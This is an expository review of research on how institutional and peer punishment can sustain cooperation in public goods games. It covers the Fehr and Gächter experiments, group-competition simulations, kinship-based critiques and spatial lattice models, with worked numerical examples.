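# Institutional punishment and the evolution of cooperation in structured populations since Fehr and Gächter

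## The free-rider problem and the cost of punishing

A public good, such as street lighting, is something that everyone in a group can use whether or not they helped to pay for it. People who use it without paying are free-riders, and if there are many of them, the good may never be provided. Punishing free-riders is an old remedy. In peer punishment, individuals fine free-riders themselves and bear the cost of doing so. In institutional punishment, people leave the fining to a shared arrangement, such as a fund they pay into beforehand or a central authority. Someone has to pay for either kind of punishment, and people who leave this to others do better than those who pay. Evolutionary game theorists, who study how behaviours spread when individuals copy the more successful ones, have therefore had trouble explaining how punishment could arise and persist. Since 2002 they have looked for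 answers in population structure (who meets whom, and who copies whom) and in the rules of the game, such as whether people may opt out and whether they punish alone or together.

### The experiments of Fehr and Gächter

Much of this work responds to two experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter 2000) reports on 112 students at the University of Zurich who played in anonymous groups of four. In every period each student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor got back 0.4 tokens while the group as a whole got 1.6. The students played ten periods with a punishment stage and ten without.

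In the punishment stage, players saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign each of them up to ten points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings from that period. The first two points cost the punisher one token each, and later points cost more, so that assigning ten points cost 30 tokens. Some students stayed with the same three partners throughout, while others joined a new, randomly drawn group every period from a session of 24. Even among partners, the screen listed the others' contributions in random order, so nobody could build up a reputation or retaliate for an offence from an earlier period.

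Fehr and Gächter chose these rules to remove any selfish reason to punish. A player who cares only about money never pays for punishment in the last period. Others who know this expect no punishment and contribute nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. The standard prediction for every treatment was therefore zero contributions and zero punishment, but when the students could punish, both were far above zero.

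| Mean contribution (of 20 tokens) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all periods | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, final period | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all periods | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, final period | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Among partners, 82.5% gave everything they had in the final period with punishment, while 53% of the same people gave nothing in the final period without it. Strangers gave far more when they could punish but never settled on a common level. In the sessions that began without punishment, contributions jumped in the first period with it, so the threat alone seems to explain part of the increase.

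Players mostly fined those who gave less than the rest of their group. Each token below the others' average drew about 0.24 extra points among strangers and 0.42 among partners. Generous players also drew a few fines, an early sign of what later researchers called antisocial punishment. Among partners, players who had kept some tokens and been fined raised their contribution in the next period in 89% of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average. Among strangers, the figures were 78% and 3.8 tokens.

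The effect on earnings is less impressive. At first, groups with the punishment stage earned less than groups without it, because fines cost both the punisher and the punished. Partners earned more with punishment from the fourth period onward, and strangers only in the last two periods. In the final period, the gain was roughly 20% for partners and 10% for strangers. Part of that gain arose because cooperation was collapsing in the treatment without punishment.

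The 2002 experiment tightened the design. Players went through six rounds without punishment and six with it, and never met the same person twice, according to *Punish or perish?*, a 2007 review by Karl Sigmund, a mathematician who works on evolutionary games. The price of punishment was also simpler, with each unit of money spent taking three from the target, according to a textbook summary, Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*. Contributions again fell without punishment and rose with it, though average income was usually lower in the punishment rounds.

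Fehr and Gächter called this punishment altruistic because the punisher pays for it and gets no material return. If the free-rider reforms, only the strangers whom that player meets later benefit. The term describes who gains rather than the motive, which appears to be anger. Fehr and Gächter (1999), the working-paper version of their first study, reported that free-riding provoked strong negative emotions among cooperators, and stronger ones the further the free-rider fell below the group's standard. As *Evidence of an Alternative Currency for Altruism in Laboratory-Based Experiments* notes, the evidence in 2002 came from imagined scenarios, in which participants reported more anger at cheaters than at cooperators. This is weak evidence that anger causes punishment, since what people report about a hypothetical case may not be what motivates them in a real one. Later experiments are more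 convincing. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* cites several in which punishment rose when researchers induced anger. *Altruistic punishment is connected to trait anger, not trait altruism* found that when players could compensate a victim instead, those who punished tended to have an angry temperament but not an especially altruistic one.

Anger explains why a person punishes on a particular occasion, but not how people who pay to punish out of anger avoided losing out to calmer people who kept their money, whether over generations or over years of social learning.

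### The game, and evolution by imitation

The models simplify the experiment to a public goods game in which each of N players may contribute an amount c to a pot. The pot is multiplied by r, the synergy factor, and divided equally among all the players. If k players contribute, each contributor's payoff is rck/N − c, and each defector, who keeps the money, gets rck/N. A contribution returns only rc/N to the contributor. When r is above 1 but below N, each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the others do, yet all earn more if everyone contributes than if no one does. The Zurich game had N = 4 and r = 1.6.

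Peer punishment adds a second step. After contributing to the pot, a punisher pays γ to impose a fine of β on each defector in the group.

Each player in these models follows a fixed strategy without reasoning about it, and occasionally compares its average payoff with another player's. The further ahead the other player is, the more likely the first is to copy the other's strategy. One common rule sets the chance of copying at 1/(1 + e^(−sΔ)), where Δ is the other player's lead in payoff and s is the strength of selection. When s = 0, the chance is 1/2 whatever the payoffs. When s is large, players almost always copy someone who earns more and almost never copy someone who earns less. Players also occasionally pick a strategy at random. This exploration, which many papers call mutation, brings back strategies that have died out.

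In a well-mixed population, every player is equally likely to meet every other. In a structured population, groups, a lattice or a network limit who meets and copies whom. A strategy can invade if it can spread from a few individuals. It is stable if, once nearly everyone has it, a few newcomers with another strategy do worse. Many strategies, including punishment, are stable but cannot invade.

In a finite population, chance also affects which strategy spreads, because players sometimes copy a worse one. Theorists therefore calculate the fixation probability, which is the chance that a single newcomer's strategy takes over the whole population. For a newcomer who earns the same as everyone else, this probability is 1/M in a population of M players, and theorists compare other strategies with this neutral value.

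### Stable when common, helpless when rare

In a group of five with r = 3, c = 1, γ = 0.3 and β = 1, each contribution returns 0.6 to every member. A lone punisher among four defectors gets 0.6 from the pot, contributes 1 and spends 1.2 on fining the defectors, for a total of −1.6. Each defector gets 0.6 and loses 1 to the fine, for a total of −0.4, so punishing lowers everyone's payoff and leaves the punisher with the lowest.

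With the numbers reversed, a lone defector among four punishers collects 2.4 from the pot and pays four fines, again ending at −1.6. Each punisher collects 2.4, contributes 1 and spends 0.3 on fining the defector, which leaves 1.1, so defecting is clearly the worse choice here.

Somewhere between these cases the advantage changes hands. Suppose a large well-mixed population contains only punishers and defectors, with a share x of punishers, and groups form at random. A player then meets 4x punishers on average among the four others. The average payoff of a punisher minus that of a defector comes to −1.6 + 5.2x, which turns positive when x exceeds 4/13, about 31%. For any values of the parameters the threshold is

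x* = [c(1 − r/N) + (N − 1)γ] / [(N − 1)(β + γ)].

Above it punishers take over, and below it they vanish.

Heavier fines lower the threshold without removing it. With β = 10 it falls to just under 4%, and with β = 100 to about 0.4%, but a lone punisher in a very large population is still below it. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) reports the same pattern for peer punishment in well-mixed populations, where defectors keep a basin of attraction (a range of starting points from which they win) however strong the punishment. Even when imposing fines does not reduce the punisher's payoff (γ = 0), the threshold in the example is still 10%, because the punisher loses 0.4 by contributing.

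When a population has two stable outcomes, the one it reaches depends on its history. Raising the synergy factor from 3 to 4 leaves a population of defectors unchanged, because the threshold only drops to 27%. *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis* (2012) found this kind of dependence on history in a well-mixed game whose players cooperate and punish with some probability.

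Punishers can sometimes cross the threshold by chance. In a population of 100 with the copying rule above and weak selection (s = 0.1), a lone punisher among defectors has roughly one chance in 400 of taking over, compared with one in 100 for a neutral newcomer. A lone defector among punishers has about one chance in seven million. If these were the only two strategies and exploration were rare, punishment would take a long time to become established but would then last almost indefinitely. The time it takes to become established depends heavily on s, since at s = 1 the lone punisher's chance drops to about two in a trillion.

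### The second-order free-rider

The example has so far left out players who contribute to the pot but fine nobody. They benefit from the good behaviour that punishers enforce without sharing the cost of enforcing it. They are usually called second-order free-riders, because punishing defectors is itself a public good, as the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi had already studied with a punishment fund in the 1980s. Henrich and Boyd (2001) likewise argued that if the threat of punishment explains why people cooperate, the willingness to punish needs its own explanation, since cooperators who do not punish can exploit those who do.

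In a group with no defectors, a cooperator and a punisher earn the same, 2 each in the example. Each defector in the group puts the cooperator another 0.3 ahead. The two strategies are therefore neutral only while defectors are absent, and exploration keeps producing defectors, as *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012) points out. If 1% of the population defects at any time, cooperators earn 0.012 more per game than punishers. That difference is tiny beside an income of nearly 2, but it always favours cooperators.

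At first, the loss of punishers does no visible harm. Defecting saves a player 0.4, and a defector can expect fines of 0.4 when punishers make up a tenth of the population, so any larger share keeps defectors out. When the share falls below a tenth, defectors earn more than both kinds of contributor. *Punish, but not too hard* (2010) describes the same sequence in well-mixed groups, where the punishers tend to disappear first and their absence weakens the cooperators who had relied on their punishing.

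In the earlier population of 100, still with s = 0.1, the population consists of punishers more than 99.9% of the time if defection is the only other strategy. If cooperators are added, it consists of defectors about 72% of the time, punishers 23% and cooperators 5%. These figures assume that exploration is rare enough for each newcomer's strategy to take over or die out before the next newcomer arrives, and that with three strategies the newcomer is equally likely to have either of the two missing ones. A lone cooperator among punishers has the neutral chance of taking over, one in 100, and a lone defector among cooperators then has a chance of about one in 24. Defectors are thousands of times more likely to replace punishers by this two-step route than directly. At s = 1, with cooperators present, the population consists of defectors practically all the time.

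*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), a review of evolution in finite populations, treats the two weaknesses as separate problems. Cooperators who do not punish make it easier for defectors to spread. Rare punishers suffer enormous losses while doing defectors little damage, so it is unclear how punishment first became established.

Second-order punishment, which means fining people who contribute but do not punish, is a natural solution, but Sigmund doubts that it helps much. Someone can always fine defectors and leave others to fine the contributors who do not punish. This creates a third-order free-rider, and the same problem recurs at each higher order. When nearly everyone punishes at a high order, there are few offences of any kind, so players who would skip the higher-order fines go unnoticed and can spread by drift. The extra severity also doesn't help at the start, because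 a rare punisher among defectors has even more punishing to do. Sigmund also noted that experiments up to 2007 had not found people punishing in this way.

Henrich and Boyd cite earlier work suggesting that if punishers privately gain more from punishing than they lose by it, punishment can spread when it is rare but cannot rise above a modest frequency.

### Three tests for any explanation

An account of how punishment evolved has to show both that a few punishers can invade a population of defectors and that punishers, once common, can persist against defectors and against cooperators who leave the punishing to others. Models often demonstrate only one of the two.

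The third test is whether the population gains. In the example, players earn 2 each in a population of all punishers and 0 in a population of all defectors. But as punishers spread through a population of defectors, average income first falls. At the 31% threshold, punishers and defectors both average about −0.49, less than they would earn if nobody contributed or punished. Average income rises above zero again only when punishers exceed 8/13 of the population, about 62%. The Zurich students saw a similar but milder pattern, with losses in the early periods and gains later.

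Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that punishment can stabilise any behaviour, including behaviour that leaves everyone worse off. Suppose a custom obliges everyone to throw away one unit of income, and those who follow it fine those who refuse, with the same fine and the same cost of imposing it as before. A lone refuser among four enforcers saves 1 unit and loses 4 in fines. The custom takes hold once 42% of a large population follows and enforces it, and everybody then earns −1 instead of the 0 they would earn without it.

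## Punishers in competing groups

Because punishment can sustain almost any custom, neighbouring groups may settle into quite different habits. If cooperative groups tend to displace the others, punishment can spread with them, even though punishers are at a disadvantage within each group. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson explored this possibility in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003), using a computer simulation of cultural rather than genetic evolution. Strategies spread by imitation, and a group that loses a conflict adopts the winner's habits, though its members need not die.

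### The simulation

The population has 128 groups of N members, each of whom is a defector, a cooperator or a punisher. Each period represents a year and has five steps.

1. Cooperators and punishers contribute at a cost of 0.2 each, but 2% of the time they fail to do so by mistake. Everyone in the group shares the benefit, which comes to 0.5 a head if all contribute.
2. Each punisher fines every member who did not contribute. A fine costs the target 0.8/N and the punisher 0.2/N.
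3. Each player meets another, who comes from the same group 99% of the time and from a different group 1% of the time. A player with payoff w copies one with payoff w′ with probability w′/(w + w′).
4. Groups pair off at random, and each pair has a 1.5% chance of a contest. If the shares of members who failed to contribute are d₁ and d₂, the first group wins with probability 1/2 + (d₂ − d₁)/2. The loser becomes a copy of the winner.
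5. One player in a hundred switches at random to one of the other two strategies.

The contest rate of 1.5% a year is based on estimates for small-scale societies. At that rate, a group has a contest about every 67 years and loses one about every 133. A group's chance of winning depends only on how much its members contribute, so a group of cooperators who never punish is as likely to win as a group of punishers.

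The original article does not state a baseline income. *Model 11*, an online tutorial that rebuilds the simulation in code, gives everyone an income of 1 because the copying rule breaks down when payoffs are negative. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* (Shin, Vallury and colleagues, 2022) does the same. The tutorial leaves out the shared benefit of 0.5. This omission makes little difference to competition within a group because every member receives the benefit.

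### A disadvantage that shrinks

Let x be the share of cooperators in a group and y the share of punishers. In a large group, leaving mistakes aside, the payoffs are

- cooperator: 1 + 0.5(x + y) − 0.2
- defector: 1 + 0.5(x + y) − 0.8y
- punisher: 1 + 0.5(x + y) − 0.2 − 0.2(1 − x − y)

Without punishers, a cooperator earns 0.2 less than a defector, no matter how common cooperators are. A punisher earns less than a cooperator by 0.2 times the share of defectors, which is 0.1 when half the group defects and 0.02 when a tenth does. When everyone intends to contribute, punishers punish only the 2% who fail to by mistake, and their disadvantage falls to 0.004, a fiftieth of the 0.2 that a cooperator loses by contributing.

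This asymmetry matters because contests have a weak effect. With the tutorial's payoffs, imitation in a mixed group without punishers lowers the share of cooperators, x, by roughly 0.11x(1 − x) a year. Contests raise the share of cooperators in the whole population by 0.015 times the variance of that share across groups. Contests outweigh imitation only if more than about 88% of the variation in strategy lies between groups, so nearly every group must be close to uniform. Groups of four become uniform by chance quite quickly, but large groups don't, and mixing and random switching keep putting defectors into them.

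Once punishers make up more than a quarter of a group, defectors earn less than cooperators, and imitation starts to remove defection instead of spreading it. Fehr and Fischbacher point out in *The nature of human altruism* that this preserves the differences between groups on which contests act. Contests then have to offset only the slow replacement of punishers by cooperators who do not punish. They do so indirectly, since a group that has lost its punishers soon fills with defectors and begins to lose contests.

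Boyd and colleagues tested this explanation by reducing punishers' payoffs by a fixed amount whether or not anyone defected. According to Cooney's (2024) summary in *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model*, the punishers' disadvantage then no longer shrank, and altruistic punishment was harder to sustain.

### How much cooperation survives

In the original simulations, cooperation increased with the size of the fine and the frequency of contests, and decreased as punishers lost more of their own payoff by punishing. Boyd and colleagues ran each setting ten times for 2,000 simulated years, with groups of up to 256, and averaged the second half of each run. The tutorial reports single runs of the same length.

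| Setting in *Model 11* | Group size | Share contributing |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 84% |
| Baseline | 32 | 70% |
| Mixing between groups raised from 1% to 5% | 32 | 42% |
| Punishment but no contests | 32 | 16% |
| Contests but no punishment | 32 | 10% |

The last figure amounts to almost no cooperation, because random switching alone would keep about 9% of the population contributing. Punishment without contests does little better, so in groups of this size, cooperation in the model requires both punishment and contests. The model's sensitivity to mixing is a weakness, because 5% mixing removes a large part of the effect even though people still imitate members of their own group 95% of the time.

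Fehr and Fischbacher's own simulations are less favourable. They used 64 groups instead of 128 and averaged 100 runs for each group size. Without punishment, cooperation broke down in groups of 16 or more. With punishment of defectors, groups of 32 kept a cooperation rate of 40%, well below the tutorial's 70%. The smaller number of groups may explain part of the gap, and a single run, like the tutorial's, is a poor guide to the average. In both sets of simulations, punishing defectors extends cooperation to groups of a few dozen, but results for much larger groups depend on further assumptions. In the tutorial, cooperation persisted in groups of 64 when contests were twice as frequent. In Fehr and Fischbacher's simulations, cooperation rates of 70% to 80% in groups of several hundred required second-order punishment as well.

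### Where the first punishers come from

Every run of the original simulation began with one group made up entirely of punishers and 127 groups made up entirely of defectors. Punishers were therefore less than 1% of the population, but they never had to face a majority of defectors in their own group. (On a lattice, a cluster of neighbours can give similar protection.) The simulation shows that punishment can spread from one group to the rest, but not how it took over the first group.

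That step is easy in small groups but hard in large ones. With the baseline costs and fines, punishers earn more than defectors once there are two of them in a group of four, 13 in a group of 32, or 103 in a group of 256. The tutorial suggests that drift or individual learning might have produced the first punishing group. But in a group of 32 defectors, random switching produces a new punisher only about once every six years, and imitation tends to remove each one before a dozen others can join. Three of the same authors later addressed this problem in a 2010 model in which punishers first signal their intent and act only when a quorum is ready, as Scientific American's *punishing cheaters* describes.

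Bowles and Gintis (2003), in *The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, model bands of hunter-gatherers as 20 groups of 20, initially with no punishers. Each member who works adds 0.2 to the output the group shares and lowers their own payoff by 0.1. Offspring inherit their parent's type, with a 1% chance of mutation. Punishers expel members they catch shirking, and those expelled live alone at a disadvantage until a group admits them.

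Selfish members of these groups don't always defect, but work only as much as they think necessary given the cost of expulsion and the number of punishers around them. If expulsion costs 0.3 and a fifth of the group punishes, a selfish member works about 35% of the time. Even a few punishers therefore benefit somewhat from punishing, although they share the benefit with everyone else.

When everyone started out selfish, punishers became established after as few as 500 periods. At that mutation rate, some group soon acquired enough punishers by chance to enforce work, then grew and sent migrants elsewhere. In the long run, 37% of the population were punishers, 25% were cooperators and 38% were selfish, and the average shirking rate was 11%.

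The history of one group shows why cooperators did not take over. It formed in period 320 with roughly equal numbers of the three types, and its punishers soon drove out the selfish members. From about period 330, cooperators displaced the punishers. By period 340 few punishers remained, and within ten periods selfish members had multiplied at the cooperators' expense. The group shrank and broke up in period 390. Across the whole population, the poor record of groups dominated by cooperators roughly offset the cooperators' advantage within groups.

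In Bowles and Gintis's model, punishers rarely invaded when groups averaged more than about 120 members. With 20 groups and a mutation rate below 0.2%, shirking took about 30,000 periods on average to first fall below 10%, although it fell that far much sooner in populations of 50 groups. Bowles and Gintis stress that their model needs no group extinctions, but this is true only in a narrow sense, because groups that shrink below six members disband and migrants from the largest groups take over their sites. Letting groups shrink to a single member before disbanding gave similar long-run results, however, so expulsion and differences in growth seem to matter more than the disbanding rule.

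### Kinship, and whether punishing is altruistic

In both models people mostly learn from, or descend from, members of their own group. Biologists have objected that this brings in kinship under another name. Lehmann, Rousset and colleagues (2007), in *Strong Reciprocity or Strong Ferocity*, worked out the consequences with equations rather than simulations. In their model, helping costs C_H and gives others in the group a total benefit B. Punishing costs C_P and does total damage D when none of the others help. If the two habits always go together, the combination can spread from a few carriers when

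R(D + 2C_P + C_H) > C_H + C_P.

Here R is relatedness, which measures how much more likely two people are to have inherited the trait from a common ancestor if they belong to the same group than if they belong to different groups. The ancestor can be cultural, such as a shared teacher.

The benefit of helping does not appear in this condition. Helping lets neighbours raise more offspring, but those offspring compete for places with the helper's own kin, and the two effects cancel. Punishers in effect use helping as a marker of whom to spare, and the trait spreads because punishing reduces the number of competitors who lack it.

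Whether such punishing counts as altruistic depends on group size. Suppose an individual loses 0.01 by helping and 0.01 by punishing, the benefit of help is 0.2, the damage from punishment is 0.5, and a fifth of the young leave their group. The trait can then spread when rare in groups of up to about 45. In groups of ten, the punisher gains slightly because fewer rivals compete with its offspring. In larger groups, the punisher has fewer surviving offspring than a defector would, and the trait's spread depends on benefits to relatives.

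Part of the dispute is therefore over the meaning of "altruistic". Bowles and Gintis call punishment altruistic because punishers do worse than other members of their group. Lehmann and colleagues count every effect on the punisher's own reproduction, including that of having fewer competitors.

They also found that if people can acquire helping and punishing separately, punishing can invade a population of defectors only when it benefits the punisher directly. Once helping is already fairly common, punishing can spread even if it leaves the punisher worse off. Boyd and colleagues' simulation rules out this separation because it has no strategy that punishes without contributing, and players copy whole strategies. That assumption may suit a moral norm that people learn as a whole ("do your share and don't let others get away with less"), but it needs evidence.

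Lehmann and colleagues also found that, without the contests, the imitation rule used by Boyd and colleagues favours punishers much less than genetic inheritance does. Most copying happens within the group, so a contributor who raises the payoffs of other members, including defectors, makes them more likely to be copied. Group replacement alone strongly favours helping. The tutorial's figure of 16% without contests fits this analysis. The analysis is also consistent with Boyd and colleagues' argument that punishment and group competition work only in combination. But the explanation then depends on how often groups actually replaced one another, and on whether the winners' habits completely replaced the losers'.

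Andy Gardner and Stuart West found in *Cooperation and punishment, especially in humans* (2004) that relatedness directly works against punishing. In their analysis, the advantage of punishing is that punishers receive more cooperation than others do. This can happen without kinship if people cooperate more with those who are likely to punish them. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) likewise argues that modest punishment can bring about a good deal of cooperation with no selection between groups.

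Players in the 2003 simulation cannot adjust in this way, and the Zurich experiments prevented punishers from building a reputation. Lehmann and colleagues suspect that people bring habits suited to dealing with acquaintances into the laboratory. They argue that neither cultural nor genetic group selection explains generosity towards strangers one will never meet again, because both favour behaviour suited to groups whose members share ancestry.

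Bowles and Gintis had tested how much kinship mattered before the criticism appeared. They measured relatedness in their groups at about 10%, then assigned newborns to random groups. When they reassigned every newborn, shirking rose from 11% to 24% and the share of punishers fell from 37% to 22%. Kinship clearly helped, but most of the cooperation survived when newborns no longer stayed near their parents.

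Fehr and Fischbacher tested whether people in the laboratory can tell when their reputation is at stake. In their experiment, one person proposed how to divide ten units of money, and the other could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Responders insisted on about three units when later partners could not learn of their past decisions, and on more than four when they could. Of the 94 responders, 82% demanded more when their reputation was at stake, so they evidently understood the difference. The experiment cannot rule out that the demand for three units is itself a habit from everyday life.

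Defenders of the group account have also relaxed the requirement for conquest. According to *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*, groups can compete by attracting migrants or by being copied because of their prestige, and this competition selects beneficial norms from the many that punishment could stabilise. This makes the account more plausible for peaceful societies, but the 1.5% contest rate doesn't apply to these processes, so each needs its own estimate.

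There is little direct evidence that punishment evolved through group competition. Ethnographic records describe victorious groups imposing their norms on the defeated, but Fehr and Fischbacher considered these cases suggestive rather than conclusive. In 2003 they also knew of no evidence that conflict between groups makes people punish more. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, later found that people were more willing to punish defectors in their own group when it was competing with another, while competition did not affect how much they punished cooperators. One would expect this result if punishment had evolved through group competition, but also if people simply wanted their own group to win.

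### Do harsher fines make groups better off?

In the original simulation, a group's chance of winning a contest depends on how many of its members contribute, regardless of what they spend on fines. Cooney replaced the simulation with a differential equation for a very large number of very large groups, and also let the chance of winning depend on average income instead. Under the original rule, Cooney broadly confirmed the earlier findings about the cost and strength of punishment. Under the income rule, increasing the fines sometimes lowered long-run average income up to a point, beyond which further increases raised it.

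The reason is probably that fines reduce a group's total income while it still has defectors. In Cooney's model, members of a group meet in pairs, and a contributor pays 1 to give the other person 2. Punishers contribute and also pay 0.2 to take 2.5 from each defector they meet. In a group of punishers and defectors where z is the share of punishers, average income is 2.7z² − 1.7z, which is negative until punishers exceed about 63% of the group. Without punishment, average income would be z, which is never negative. A harsh fine thus makes a mixed group poorer and less likely to win a contest decided by income, even though a group of only punishers does as well as one of only cooperators. Cooney also found that making punishment more expensive can increase the share of punishers in the long run while reducing average income.

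Shin and colleagues changed the 2003 model differently, by letting players stay out of the public goods game for a fixed income. They ran each setting 100 times with groups of 20 to 120. In groups of 80 or more, this option increased cooperation if the income was between about 0.8 and 1.0. In groups of 60 or fewer, it never increased cooperation, and at an income of 1.05 it sharply reduced cooperation at every group size.

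## Peer punishment on a lattice

Punishers on a lattice have only neighbouring punishers to protect them, because there are no group boundaries. In these models, strategies spread only when players copy their neighbours, and groups don't fight or replace each other.

### How a spatial simulation runs

Each site on a grid holds one player, who never moves. Most models use a square grid whose opposite edges join up, so that every player has four neighbours. A group consists of a player and its four neighbours, so N = 5. Each player therefore belongs to five overlapping groups, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour. It uses the same strategy in all five, and its payoff is the total from all of them.

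The computer then repeatedly picks a player and one of that player's neighbours at random, and the player may copy the neighbour by the same rule as in the well-mixed models. In papers on lattices, this rule has a noise term K, which equals 1/s, so a larger K means that players make the wrong choice more often. At K = 0.5, a common setting, a player copies a neighbour whose payoff is one unit higher 88% of the time and one whose payoff is one unit lower 12% of the time.

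In one round, each player gets on average one chance to copy. A run usually starts with equal numbers of each strategy scattered at random and continues until their shares settle. The lattice has to be large because a strategy can die out by chance on a small one. The simulations in *Punish, but not too hard* had between 160,000 and nine million players and lasted up to a million rounds.

Even without punishment, a lattice helps cooperators because they form clusters and mostly interact with each other, an effect called network reciprocity. In well-mixed groups of five, defectors take over whenever r is below 5. On the square lattice with K = 0.5, cooperators survive alongside defectors once r exceeds 3.74 and eliminate them once r exceeds 5.49.

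Cooperators and defectors coexist in between because cooperators gain ground along straight fronts but lose it to defectors who appear inside their clusters. Suppose r = 3.8, each contribution costs 1, and a straight front separates the two. A cooperator on the front has 18 contributions in its five groups, including its own five, and earns 3.8 × 18/5 − 5 = 8.68. The defector opposite has seven contributions in its groups and earns 5.32, so the cooperators advance. But a single defector surrounded by cooperators earns 15.2, while each of its neighbours earns 12.48, so the neighbours tend to copy it.

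### Fines among neighbours

Hannelore Brandt, Christoph Hauert and Karl Sigmund added fines to a spatial game in *Punishment and reputation in spatial public goods games* (2003). Fines let cooperation survive at lower synergy factors, although defectors still won when the factor was small.

The lattice could end up with only defectors or with everybody contributing, depending on whether the punishers started with a large enough cluster. A lone punisher has to fine defectors in every one of its groups, so it earns very little and soon copies a neighbour. In a large cluster, most punishers have no defectors nearby to fine, and those at the edge get help from the punishers behind them. Punishers still have to cross a threshold, but it is the size of a cluster rather than their share of the whole population.

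Second-order free-riders, who cooperate but do not punish, persisted in this model. Once the defectors had gone, these free-riders earned the same as punishers, and since players copied only neighbours who earned more, no one changed strategy after that.

Brandt and colleagues also let players know who punishes, so that they could exploit those who do not. This lowered the threshold for cooperation further, and the greater willingness to cheat non-punishers paradoxically made cooperation more secure. EvoLudo's *Reward & Punishment*, an online tutorial on the model, explains that reputation makes it harder for defectors to exploit others and helps punishers break up the patches of non-punishing cooperators. Everyone then contributes and nobody has to give up payoff to fine others, but the readiness to punish still keeps new defectors out.

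High fines could also enforce cooperation when r was below 1. With r = 0.9, each player in a group of three contributors pays 1 and gets back 0.9, a loss of 0.1. A defector facing two punishers collects 0.6 from the pot and does worse than those contributors if its fines total more than 0.7. Punishment then sustains contributions that make every player poorer, which is a spatial case of Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can stabilise harmful customs.

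### How non-punishing cooperators lose

In 2010 the physicists Dirk Helbing, Attila Szolnoki, Matjaž Perc and György Szabó published two studies of the square lattice with larger and longer simulations. *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions* included four strategies: defectors, non-punishing cooperators, punishers, and defectors who punish other defectors. *Punish, but not too hard* included only one of the two punishing strategies at a time. Both studies state the fine as 4β, the amount a defector would pay if all four others in its group punished, and the cost as 4γ, the amount a punisher would pay if all four others defected. These amounts are called the full fine and the full cost below.

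A run with r = 3.8, a full cost of 0.2 and a full fine of 0.3 started with equal numbers of defectors, cooperators and punishers.

1. The random starting mixture suited defectors, who had contributors to exploit almost everywhere. They took over most of the lattice within about ten rounds, leaving small islands in which cooperators and punishers lived together.
2. Inside an island there was nobody to fine, so both kinds of contributor earned the same and copied each other at random. Because the islands were small, chance soon made most of them uniform, with only cooperators or only punishers.
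3. The islands then grew into the surrounding defectors. Cooperators and punishers now seldom had a common border, and each had to hold its own against defectors.
4. Punishers did this better. Defectors took land from the cooperators, and punishers took land from the defectors. By round 1,000 only punishers and some defectors remained.

A non-punishing cooperator still earns more than a punisher with the same neighbours. But once the two types separate into different parts of the lattice, they no longer share neighbours. The non-punishing cooperators then get little benefit from the fines that punishers impose elsewhere, so they can't free-ride on the punishers.

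To show where fines make a difference, the table gives a contributor's payoff minus that of the defector next to it in a few simple arrangements. The values of r, the cost and the fine are the same as in the run above (γ = 0.05 and β = 0.075).

| Arrangement at r = 3.8 | Contributors don't punish | All contributors punish |
|---|---|---|
| One contributor among defectors | −2.72 | −3.57 |
| Two-by-two block of contributors | −0.44 | −0.77 |
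| Three-by-three block, at a corner | +1.08 | +0.86 |
| Three-by-three block, middle of a side | +1.84 | +1.92 |
| Straight front | +3.36 | +3.54 |
| One defector among contributors | −2.72 | −1.32 |

Punishing makes it harder for one or a few contributors to get started and hardly changes the advance of a straight front. It makes the biggest difference in the last row, where a defector is inside a cluster of punishers. The defector receives 20 fines over its five groups, while each of its neighbours imposes only two. Its payoff lead over them falls by half, and the chance that it copies a neighbour it compares itself with rises from 0.4% to about 7%. Clusters of punishers therefore recover much more easily from defectors who break into them.

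The population can look very different early in a run. With r = 4.4 and a full fine and full cost of 0.1 each, non-punishing cooperators were the most common type after 100 rounds. By round 500, defectors separated them from the punishers. By round 2,000, the non-punishing cooperators had died out, leaving a large majority of punishers and a few defectors.

At r = 3.8 and a full cost of 0.1, low fines have no effect, and cooperators coexist with defectors as they would without punishment. Once the fine reaches a threshold, punishers suddenly replace the cooperators. Further increases gradually reduce the number of defectors until none are left at a full fine of about 0.33. A sufficiently large fine lets punishers prevail whatever the cost of punishing.

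If fines are high enough to eliminate defectors early, the remaining cooperators and punishers earn equal payoffs. Under this copying rule, players copy an equal earner half the time, so the mixture keeps changing, but clusters merge so slowly that Helbing and colleagues ran some simulations for ten million rounds. Punishers eventually took over, which Helbing and colleagues attribute to the majority punishers held by the time the defectors disappeared. Under pure drift, however, a strategy's chance of taking over equals its share of the population, so a majority makes takeover likely but not certain.

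A little exploration speeds up this process by supplying new defectors. In a well-mixed population, these defectors favour non-punishing cooperators over punishers, but on the lattice they favour punishers because they do more harm to clusters of cooperators than to clusters of punishers. This reversal depends on punishers losing payoff only when defectors are nearby, whereas players who contribute to a punishment fund lose payoff even when there are none.

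### Defectors who punish

*Punish, but not too hard* tested whether defectors who fine other defectors could help cooperation if no contributors punished. Such players seem to be at a double disadvantage, since they lose payoff both when they fine others and when other punishers fine them.

At r = 3.8, punishing defectors could spread alongside cooperators if the full cost of punishing was very low, below about 0.095. Ordinary defectors did best at first, but punishing defectors later formed mixed clusters with cooperators, and these clusters expanded. Within them, the punishing defectors benefited from the cooperators' contributions and kept ordinary defectors away. Both strategies had to be present for the clusters to last, because defectors replaced cooperators who had no punishers nearby and punishing defectors depended on cooperators' contributions.

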